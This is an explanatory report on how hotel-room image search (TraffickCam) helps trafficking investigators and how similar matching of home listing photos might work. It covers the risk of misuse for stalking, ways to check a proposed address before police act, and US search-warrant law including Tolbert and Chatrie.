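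Renovation makes both hotel rooms and homes harder to match. Kamath and colleagues show one hotel before and after a refit, and the two pictures have only a wall lamp in common. Almost everything else in one of them looks more like a room in a different hotel of the same chain. A hotel may refit one floor at a time, so an old photo can still match a room that hasn't been refitted yet. But a house usually has only one kitchen, so once it is refitted, there is no unchanged kitchen left for an old photo to match.

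Repeated designs should be a problem for home searches too, since property developers reuse them as hotel chains do. The 2019 system recognised the right chain far more often than the right hotel, and a home-search system might likewise recognise a developer's standard kitchen far more often than the right flat. Homes that their owners have decorated over decades should be easier to tell apart than rooms in a chain, because they don't share a standard design.

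Homes also have an important advantage over hotels, because both photos can show the same physical room and the geometric check described earlier can therefore help. Stylianou and colleagues rejected geometric matching for hotels because the query and gallery photos usually show different rooms, with the same headboard but perhaps two beds instead of one, or the desk on another wall. *AirRoom* (2025) deals with a task closer to matching homes, which is recognising a particular room again. It compares objects as well as the whole view, and reports better results than earlier methods even when the camera has moved a long way.

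The advantage disappears if the listing has no photo of the right part of the room. A hotel offers many chances for a match because a photo of any of its rooms can identify it, and the collection has about 20 professional photos of each hotel. A home's laundry room might appear in one listing photo or in none. There are also far more homes than hotels, with tens of millions in a single large country.

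The biggest difference between hotel rooms and homes may be who owns the furniture. A hotel's lamps, pictures and bedspreads belong to the hotel and stay there, often in dozens of rooms, which is why combining matches from individual objects works well. In a listing photo of a house for sale, the furniture usually belongs to the seller, who takes it away, or to a staging company, which may put the same sofa in another house the following month. An object-based system built for hotels could therefore miss the right house once its furniture is gone, or pick a different house that now has the same sofa.

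## How investigators use a hotel-room search system

TraffickCam, the app that supplied the travellers' photos in those tests, is also the public side of a search system. Analysts at the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit that helps police find missing and abused children, have used the system for about ten years. Laboratory tests end with the software's ranking, but in an investigation somebody also has to choose the picture, judge the candidates and decide what to tell the police.

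### Who supplies the photos

The idea for TraffickCam came from staff at Nix Conference & Meeting Management, an events company in St. Louis, who see hundreds of hotels a year and recognised some of the rooms in online sex advertisements. But there were too many rooms they didn't know, according to Global Sisters Report, a Catholic news site. In 2013 the company set up the Exchange Initiative to fight trafficking. Abby Stylianou, a computer scientist then at Washington University in St. Louis, built the system with Richard Souvenir of Temple University and Robert Pless of George Washington University. A congregation of Catholic sisters provided the initial funding, and a grant from the National Institute of Justice (2018), the US Justice Department's research agency, added about $1 million. A nonprofit called Imaging for Good now runs TraffickCam.

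*TraffickCam* (Stylianou, Schreier and colleagues, 2017) describes how travellers submit photos by picking their hotel from a list of those nearby, entering the room number and taking up to four pictures. According to ITPro's *Help fight sex trafficking by taking photos of hotel rooms*, the original instructions were to take two photos of the whole room, plus one of the bed and one of the bathroom. Travellers stay anonymous, but the phone sends its GPS position so that the system can check that they are at the hotel they picked. This guards against sabotage and honest mistakes, either of which could later send investigators to the wrong building. New uploads also record how each hotel looked at different times, which helps when a query image is older than the latest renovation.

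Published figures for the size of the gallery vary widely, partly because they come from different years. In October 2017, Stylianou, Schreier and colleagues counted over 2.85 million images of more than 254,000 hotels. Most of the images came from public sources such as Expedia. Travellers had contributed 188,000 images from nearly 27,000 hotels, so about nine in ten hotels had no traveller's photo. In early 2023, Global Sisters Report gave figures of 12 million images and about 500,000 hotels, with about 600,000 images from travellers. TRAILS's *App Developed by a Saint Louis University Researcher Helps Stop Human Trafficking*, from around 2022, gives only 290,000 images. That is about a tenth of the 2017 total, so it may count only travellers' photos.

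### From a masked photo to a hotel

A search often starts with a picture from an online escort advertisement or social media. The investigator first masks the victim and anything else sensitive. In the 2017 system, the masking happened on the investigator's own computer, so the server never received the hidden parts. The server then compared the masked picture with the gallery and returned a list of similar photos and their hotels within seconds.

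*TraffickCam* (Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless, 2019) describes how the investigator can limit the search to a geographical area, add search terms, or click on a result in that list to see other photos of the same hotel. If the first photo matches only the headboard, another may show whether the hotel also has the right carpet. The investigator then selects results for a report, which includes the masked query image, the search criteria and any notes.

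The investigator can also add, remove or reorder the matching photos in the report. They can use this to leave out irrelevant results, but the report then reflects one person's judgement. A police officer who sees three convincing matches from one hotel can't tell whether other hotels matched equally well unless the investigator mentions it.

Someone has to judge the candidates because the first one is often wrong. In a 2017 test with travellers' photos from 320 hotels that the network had not trained on, the right hotel came first for 19% of queries and appeared in the first 100 results for 80%. The 80% is less impressive given that 100 photos picked at random would have included the right hotel 27% of the time. By 2019, NCMEC was using the system that Stylianou and colleagues tested on Hotels-50K, where the right hotel came first for 8% of queries.

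Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless note that investigators will probably miss the right hotel if the search finds it but shows views in which the matching details aren't obvious. A test of the software alone would still count that search as a success. If the right hotel were on the list in 80% of searches and investigators recognised it in three quarters of those, they would find the hotel in only 60% of searches. The team was therefore working on ways to highlight the matching parts of two photos.

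*Testimony of Melissa Snow* (2025), given to a congressional subcommittee, describes how one search helped find a missing 17-year-old from Ohio. NCMEC's analysts found an online escort advertisement, posted in California, that appeared to show her. They searched TraffickCam with an image from the advertisement, and several results had the same bathroom countertops, sinks and towel holders, all used by one hotel chain. The analysts then looked only at hotels in the places where she had been advertised, found an exact match and told the police. She was safe 46 days after she went missing.

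Here, as often in the Hotels-50K test, the image search identified the chain but not the branch. The analysts found the branch using the locations in the advertisements. Snow doesn't say whether the police found the girl at the matching hotel or how long after the search they found her.

### Rescues and the missing success rate

Hoodline's *St. Louis Travel App Turns Hotel Snapshots Into Predator-Hunting Ammo* (2026) describes a more urgent case. Analysts ran a screenshot from a live stream through TraffickCam and identified the hotel, which helped prompt police action and a rescue. This second-hand account, labelled as AI-assisted, credits the details to the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. It doesn't give the hotel's rank in the results or explain how the analysts confirmed the match.

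A live stream gives police an unusually good chance of arriving in time. According to Global Sisters Report, offenders have usually left long before police could reach the hotel. Even then, a match can be evidence of where a trafficker took a victim.

The two cases show that the search can work on real investigative images, which tests with travellers' photos can't establish. Its success rate is unknown because nobody has published the number of failed searches. Snow says NCMEC has resolved "numerous cases" with TraffickCam, and Global Sisters Report says the center uses it daily. One search a day for ten years would be about 3,650 searches, so the success rate would be about 1% if "numerous" means 40 cases and 27% if it means 1,000.

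Organisations also choose which cases to present to Congress and are unlikely to choose one in which the search led to the wrong hotel. The Exchange Initiative told Global Sisters Report that it did not know how many rescues or prosecutions had resulted.

Even a complete count of rescues would not show how much TraffickCam contributed to each, because police might have found some of the hotels without it. In 2019, Jason Fields of the Thomson Reuters Foundation reported that it was unclear whether the Hotels-50K search had directly saved anyone. Staca Shehan of NCMEC told him that a couple of advertisements had produced leads, but that many factors contribute to a child's recovery. In a second case from Snow's testimony, TraffickCam matched a bedspread, an accent wall and the flooring to a hotel in Pennsylvania. Snow lists the case as resolved but does not describe what happened after the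 match.

### Identical rooms and single objects

Stylianou described two of the system's main difficulties to Global Sisters Report in early 2023. The first is that chains renovate their rooms to look alike. She said that every Motel 6 in the country now looked exactly the same, so a scratch on a lamp could be an important clue. But with 12 million images of 500,000 hotels, the gallery averages 24 images per hotel, too few to show every lamp in most hotels.

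The second is that photos of victims often show only one object, such as a carpet or a picture on the wall, and Stylianou said the AI "doesn't work as well" on these. The team responded by asking travellers to photograph specific objects as well as the room, and built models to recognise them. The object-based systems described earlier suggest this can help, but Stylianou gave no figures for how much it improved searches in real cases.

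404 Media's example, a washing machine, is also a single object. But asking for close-ups would be harder with property listings, because sellers and their agents choose what to photograph.

### The case for wider use

Investigators have good reason to want more tools like this. Shehan (2026) says in *Testimony of Staca Shehan* that traffickers limit how much their advertisements show of a child's face and other identifying features. NCMEC has found other exploited children through a logo on a sports uniform and through a T-shirt that seemed to show a company's logo and phone number. If a picture has no such clue, the room may be the best lead.

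In another of Shehan's cases, from February 2026, NCMEC used metadata from images of an infant's abuse to find a possible residence in Louisiana. Within five hours of receiving the information, the authorities had identified the infant and arrested the offender. If a messaging app had removed the metadata, a tool that matches rooms to property listings might still have found the address. TraffickCam could not have done so because it covers only hotels.

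There is also a case for letting more investigators search TraffickCam itself. Snow says only NCMEC can search it. NCMEC's mission covers children, so police can ask it for help with a missing or trafficked child, but officers looking for a trafficked adult may have no way to use the system.

Relying on one organisation could also cause delays. Online platforms sent NCMEC 105,877 reports of child sex trafficking in 2025, up from 8,480 in 2023, according to Shehan. The increase is largely due to a 2024 law that made reporting compulsory, but someone still has to process the reports. In one of Snow's cases, traffickers moved two children so quickly that police couldn't recover them even with current advertisements. Snow told Congress that narrowing a lead from a city to a specific hotel can greatly shorten a child's ordeal (NCMEC, 2025).

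### What restricted access does and doesn't prevent

The same search could help someone find a person who doesn't want to be found. Stylianou told Fields that the team had "created a piece of software that helps locate people" and that others could easily abuse it. Global Sisters Report gives the example of an aggrieved partner looking for an ex in hiding.

The builders responded mainly by restricting access, and the rules have become stricter over time. In 2017, police officers could get access once the team had verified that they worked on sex trafficking cases. By early 2023, very few people had access, almost all use went through NCMEC, and the operators monitored every query. By December 2025, only NCMEC could search.

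The system also doesn't use facial recognition, partly to protect victims' identities. This does little to stop a former partner who already knows who is in the photo and wants to know where it was taken. Masking the person in the photo can also make misuse harder for query monitors to spot, because a stalker's photo could look just like one from an investigation. The monitors would therefore also need to know which case each search was for.

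Restricting access keeps the public out and leaves fewer queries to monitor, but it can't guarantee that authorised users won't abuse the system. When the app launched, the Daily Dot pointed out that its users were trusting police not to abuse such tools. Police have abused other location tools that were limited to official use. Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists more than 100 incidents involving automated licence plate readers, including romantic stalking. The institute is a critic of these cameras, its list doesn't show what share of searches were abusive, and plate readers have far more users than TraffickCam.

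Access rules also can't stop someone from building a separate system, because they protect only TraffickCam's own search and full gallery. Stylianou's team published Hotels-50K to encourage research, and Kamath and colleagues released another collection for the same reason. Travel sites show hotel rooms to anyone, and the AI agent described earlier identified a hotel chain using ordinary web tools.

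The danger would be greater with private homes, because a match can lead directly to the front door of someone who can't easily move. A hotel match leads to a building with many rooms, which the person may leave the next day. 404 Media describes Raven as a police tool. If that means any officer can use it, access is wider than it was for TraffickCam even in 2017, when officers had to show that they worked on trafficking cases.

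## Checking a proposed address before police act on it

Whoever runs the search, someone has to decide whether the address it returns is good enough to act on. 404 Media's *LAPD Eyes 'GeoSpy', an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds* reports that GeoSpy, a different tool from Raven, can sometimes name a specific address from an interior photo with no view of the street. The Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office described GeoSpy as promising for "developing investigative leads" in an internal email quoted in 404 Media's *Cops Are Buying 'GeoSpy', an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds*. A lead gives police a reason to look further, but if they force the door of the wrong home, they frighten people who have nothing to do with the case and fail to reach a victim who is elsewhere.

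### When the appliance agrees but the room does not

Fixed features such as windows, pipes and tiles are the most useful to compare, and their positions usually reveal more than their style. Two homes may have the same tiles, but tilers cut them to fit each wall, so the last column before a corner may be narrow in one home and full width in the other. Tiles also work as a ruler, because a pipe that leaves the wall five tiles to the right of a window is five tiles to the right in every photo of that wall, whatever the camera's angle or zoom.

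Suppose the query image shows a washing machine against a tiled wall, and the top result is a listing photo of a utility room with the same model of washing machine.

| Feature | Query image | Listing photo | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washing machine | White, detergent drawer on the left | Same model, drawer on the left | Agrees |
| Tiles | White, 15 cm square | White, 15 cm square | Agrees |
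| Water pipe | Five tiles to the right of the window | Five tiles to the left of the window | Contradicts |
| Narrow column of cut tiles | Right-hand corner | Left-hand corner | Contradicts |

The washing machines in the two pictures match, but the pipe and the cut tiles are on opposite sides. Before rejecting the listing, an examiner should consider harmless explanations, such as the query photo having been flipped, as some phones do with selfies. Flipping it back would make the pipe and tiles match the listing, but it would also put the detergent drawer on the right, and this model has it on the left. The photo was therefore probably not flipped, and the pictures probably show different rooms. The developer probably built flats in mirror-image pairs, and the search found a flat of the same design instead of the home in the query photo. Software could easily make this mistake because embeddings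 hold little information about layout and the inliers could all lie on the front of the machine.

One unexplained difference between the query image and the listing can outweigh a dozen matching features, because flats built from the same plan share almost all their features. But many differences can be explained, since the owner may have retiled the wall or somebody may have altered the query image. SigmaLive's *Dark web investigation led to girl’s rescue from years of abuse* describes a US case in which the abuser cropped or altered anything identifiable in pictures of a 12-year-old girl, although a clue to her location remained visible. Writing down the fixed features in the query image before opening the listing should also help, because a convincing match tempts people to look only for similarities.

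### The date of the listing photo

Listing photos can be older than the listing, because an agent can reuse pictures from an earlier sale. The date a photo was taken affects how much weight a contradiction deserves. If the two pictures were taken a month apart, a pipe in a different place is strong evidence against the match, but if they were taken ten years apart, a new bathroom could explain it.

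The date also affects who might be living there, because homes usually go on the market when somebody is about to leave. If the query image is older than the sale, the people in it may have moved out, and police would find a different household at the correct address. If the query image is newer, the sellers named in the property records may have no connection with the case.

### Evidence from outside the picture

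Even a careful comparison can't separate two identical rooms, so police also need evidence that does not come from the image. In one of the earlier examples, about 64% of the addresses the system names are right, so of every 1,000 addresses, 640 are right and 360 are wrong. Suppose police compare each address with the approximate location of the internet connection used to upload the photo, and that this location fits 90% of the right addresses but only 2% of the wrong ones. Then 576 right addresses and about 7 wrong ones pass the check, so about 99% of the addresses that pass are right.

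Suppose police instead use a second AI model to compare the same two photos. It accepts 90% of the right addresses, but it also accepts 80% of the wrong ones because it mistakes identical flats for each other, as the first system did. That leaves 576 right addresses and 288 wrong ones, so an address that both models accept is right 67% of the time, barely more than the 64% before the check.

Police can't check a proposed address against outside evidence they already used to choose which homes the tool searches, because every address Raven returns will fit that evidence, including the wrong ones.

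### What a highlighted region explains

Some software can show an examiner which parts of a photo produced the match. The similarity score alone does not reveal this, as *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) points out. Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks*, found a way to divide the score among the regions of a photo. If a network averages its local features to make the embedding, the cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each region:

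similarity = (a₁ · b + a₂ · b + … + a₄₉ · b) / Z

Here a₁ to a₄₉ are the local features of 49 regions in a 7 × 7 grid over the query image. The other photo's embedding is b, and Z is a scaling factor shared by all regions. The terms add up exactly to the score, and colouring each region by its term produces a heat map.

One of their examples shows why such a map can't prove a location. Two photos of hotel rooms had a high similarity score, and the map highlighted similar lights mounted on the headboards. The map explained the score well, but the rooms were in different hotels. In their later work on TraffickCam, Stylianou and colleagues gave matching parts of two photos the same colour. For another pair of rooms from different hotels, the colours matched similar headboards but also matched the bedding in one photo to the carpet in the other, which would give an investigator good reason to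 distrust the result.

A heat map is much worse at revealing contradictions. In the mirror-image flats, it might highlight the pipe as a match even though the pipe is on the wrong side of the window.

It may be more useful to ask why the system chose this home over a similar one. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes "Why Husky?" from "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?", and criticises existing tests of heat maps for concentrating on the first, simpler question. Suppose home A scores 0.92 and home B scores 0.89, and the washing machine contributes 0.50 to each. The washing machine would be the brightest area on both maps, but it would not explain why A came first. The difference of 0.03 comes from the rest of the room, so an examiner should look there.

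Another method is to cover part of a photo and see how the score changes. *Where is this?* (2018) did this with street photos, moving a block across the query image and recording at each position how similar the image remained to its best match. The areas that mattered most included street lamps, signs and the corners of buildings. *InfoCIR* (2026) describes methods that alter the candidate photo instead. An examiner could hide the washing machine and search again. If the proposed home drops from first place to five hundredth, the match depended mainly on the machine.

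A convincing heat map may not even explain the score correctly. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, warns that nobody can tell by looking at a map whether it reflects what the model used. In earlier tests it reviews, maps from some methods could stay much the same when the model's parameters changed, and several methods were about as good as random at picking out the important features. Dividing the score into exact terms avoids part of this problem. But each region's features also contain information from the surrounding picture, so the map shows only roughly where a contribution came from.

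### What a warrant requires

US police normally need a warrant to search a home. The Fourth Amendment allows a warrant only if there is probable cause, supported by a sworn statement, and the warrant "particularly" describes the place to be searched and the people or things sought (quoted in Bomboy, 2026, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*). In an emergency, such as abuse in progress, police may be able to enter without a warrant. A quick check of the address matters even more then, because no judge will see the evidence first.

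Probable cause means a "fair probability" that evidence of a crime will be found in a particular place, according to the standard quoted in *State v. Tolbert* (Court of Appeals of Ohio, 2025). The judge also considers how old the information is and whether it connects the crime, the objects sought and the place. In a Cincinnati case, an officer's sworn statement, or affidavit, described a man's drug dealing and the apartment where police believed he lived but did not connect the two (Ohio First District Court of Appeals, 2024).

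An uncorroborated match provides at best part of this. If there is a 64% chance that the address is right, and a 50% chance that the right address still contains evidence, the chance of finding evidence there is 32%. Courts have not set a minimum percentage, so it is unclear whether 32% is enough. If police don't know how often the tool is wrong, the judge can't make even this rough estimate.

A street address with a flat number can meet the requirement of a particular description even when it is the wrong address, so it can make a weak match look stronger than it is. If the match can't distinguish between 80 identical flats, police have no basis for naming one of them, and a warrant for all 80 would expose at least 79 uninvolved households to a search.

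*Tolbert* involved an affidavit that left out how police obtained a match. Cleveland police were investigating a fatal shooting in February 2024 and had video of the suspect. They sent pictures of a man who resembled him to a regional intelligence centre, which ran them through the face-recognition tool Clearview AI and returned a name. The centre warned in its report that such results were "investigative leads" and not for use in court filings. But the affidavit for a search of the man's apartment said only that police had "received an identification" through the centre.

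The trial judge excluded everything police found there, including a gun. In September 2025 the Court of Appeals of Ohio reversed that order and sent the case back, because the judge had not ruled on whether the affidavit contained false or misleading statements or omissions. *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), from the defence lawyers' association NACDL, summarises a brief from a later appeal. The brief argued that the search had returned photos of several people and that the affidavit concealed this. The state had argued that the affidavit was not misleading and that police had probable cause.

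The legal test is useful for room matches too. A court sets aside any statement that an officer knew to be false or made with reckless disregard for the truth, then asks whether the rest still amounts to probable cause. For omissions, it asks whether the missing facts would have changed the result. In *Tolbert*, police needed the name from the face match to look up the parole record that gave the man's address. But officers had also watched a man they believed to be the suspect enter the apartment, and that observation would remain without the match. For a room, the facts to disclose would include other addresses with similar scores, the age of the listing photo and any contradictions.

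### The ruling on phone location records

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerns an earlier step, when police search a large collection of data to decide whom or what to investigate. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Police obtained a geofence warrant, which ordered Google to provide location records for phones within 150 metres of the building. Google supplied anonymous records for 19 users. Police chose nine to examine further, then asked for the names of three. One was Okello Chatrie, who later pleaded guilty but appealed over the use of the records.

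On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining Chatrie's location records was a search under the Fourth Amendment. The government had argued that two hours of records revealed too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had given up his privacy by sharing his location with Google. It relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people generally can't expect privacy in information they voluntarily give to a business. The Court rejected both arguments, saying that phone users had "not truly shared" their location in the normal sense of wanting someone else to see or use it.

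The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the federal appeals court, which must consider whether each step met the requirements of probable cause and particularity. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have found the later steps invalid because police chose which phones to examine more closely without returning to a magistrate. Even if the warrant was invalid, the evidence may still be admissible under the good-faith exception, which covers police who reasonably relied on a defective warrant, but the Court did not decide whether the exception applies.

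### Public listings and private homes

*Chatrie* does not settle whether comparing a photo with property listings is a search. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), a briefing from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), police conduct a search if they obtain information by physically intruding on a protected area or violate an expectation of privacy that society recognises as reasonable. Getting the query image may itself require a warrant, as searching an arrested person's phone normally does.

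Listings are arguably different because they are advertisements. Sellers want strangers to see the photos, whereas Google's users did not want anyone to see their movements. Police who look at a listing learn what any house-hunter could. In his dissent, Justice Alito cites older rulings that people can't expect privacy in rubbish left at the kerb and that police don't need a warrant to look down from an aircraft. A match also gives one address instead of a record of someone's movements. And if a tool uses only public photos, no company has to hand over customers' private records, although it is unclear from the reporting how Raven obtained its photos.

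The opposing argument is that the search reveals where somebody took the query image, which the listing does not. A person who posts a picture of a laundry room may reasonably expect it not to reveal their address. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Chatrie* that a new technology should not change what people had reasonably thought they could keep from the government. It also cited a ruling that using even a simple radio beeper can be a search if it shows that an object or person was inside a private home. A photo matched to a home may show the same thing. The current resident may also never have published anything, because the listing could come from a landlord or a previous owner.

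Both arguments have weaknesses. The beeper gave police information from inside a home that they could not otherwise have observed, while in a room search both photos may already be public. But linking two public photos without a warrant is not necessarily lawful. In *Carpenter v. United States*, its 2018 ruling on phone records, the Court found that people can expect privacy in the whole of their movements, even though many of them take place in public.

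Lawyers expect disputes over how far *Chatrie* extends. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) suggests that the ruling may affect other searches of large databases for unknown suspects, such as requests for everyone who typed certain words into Google. The law firm Paul Weiss expects litigation over requests to match a police photo against a database of faces. It also notes that state courts have disagreed about keyword searches, since Colorado's required a warrant in 2023 and Pennsylvania's did not in 2025.

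If a court decided that comparing a photo with listings was a search, it would also have to decide what would make a warrant for it valid. A warrant to compare one photo with every listing in a state would cover an enormous number of homes, nearly all of them irrelevant to the case. Chatrie similarly argued that the first step of the geofence search was like an unconstitutional general warrant, and the appeals court is now considering that question, among others.
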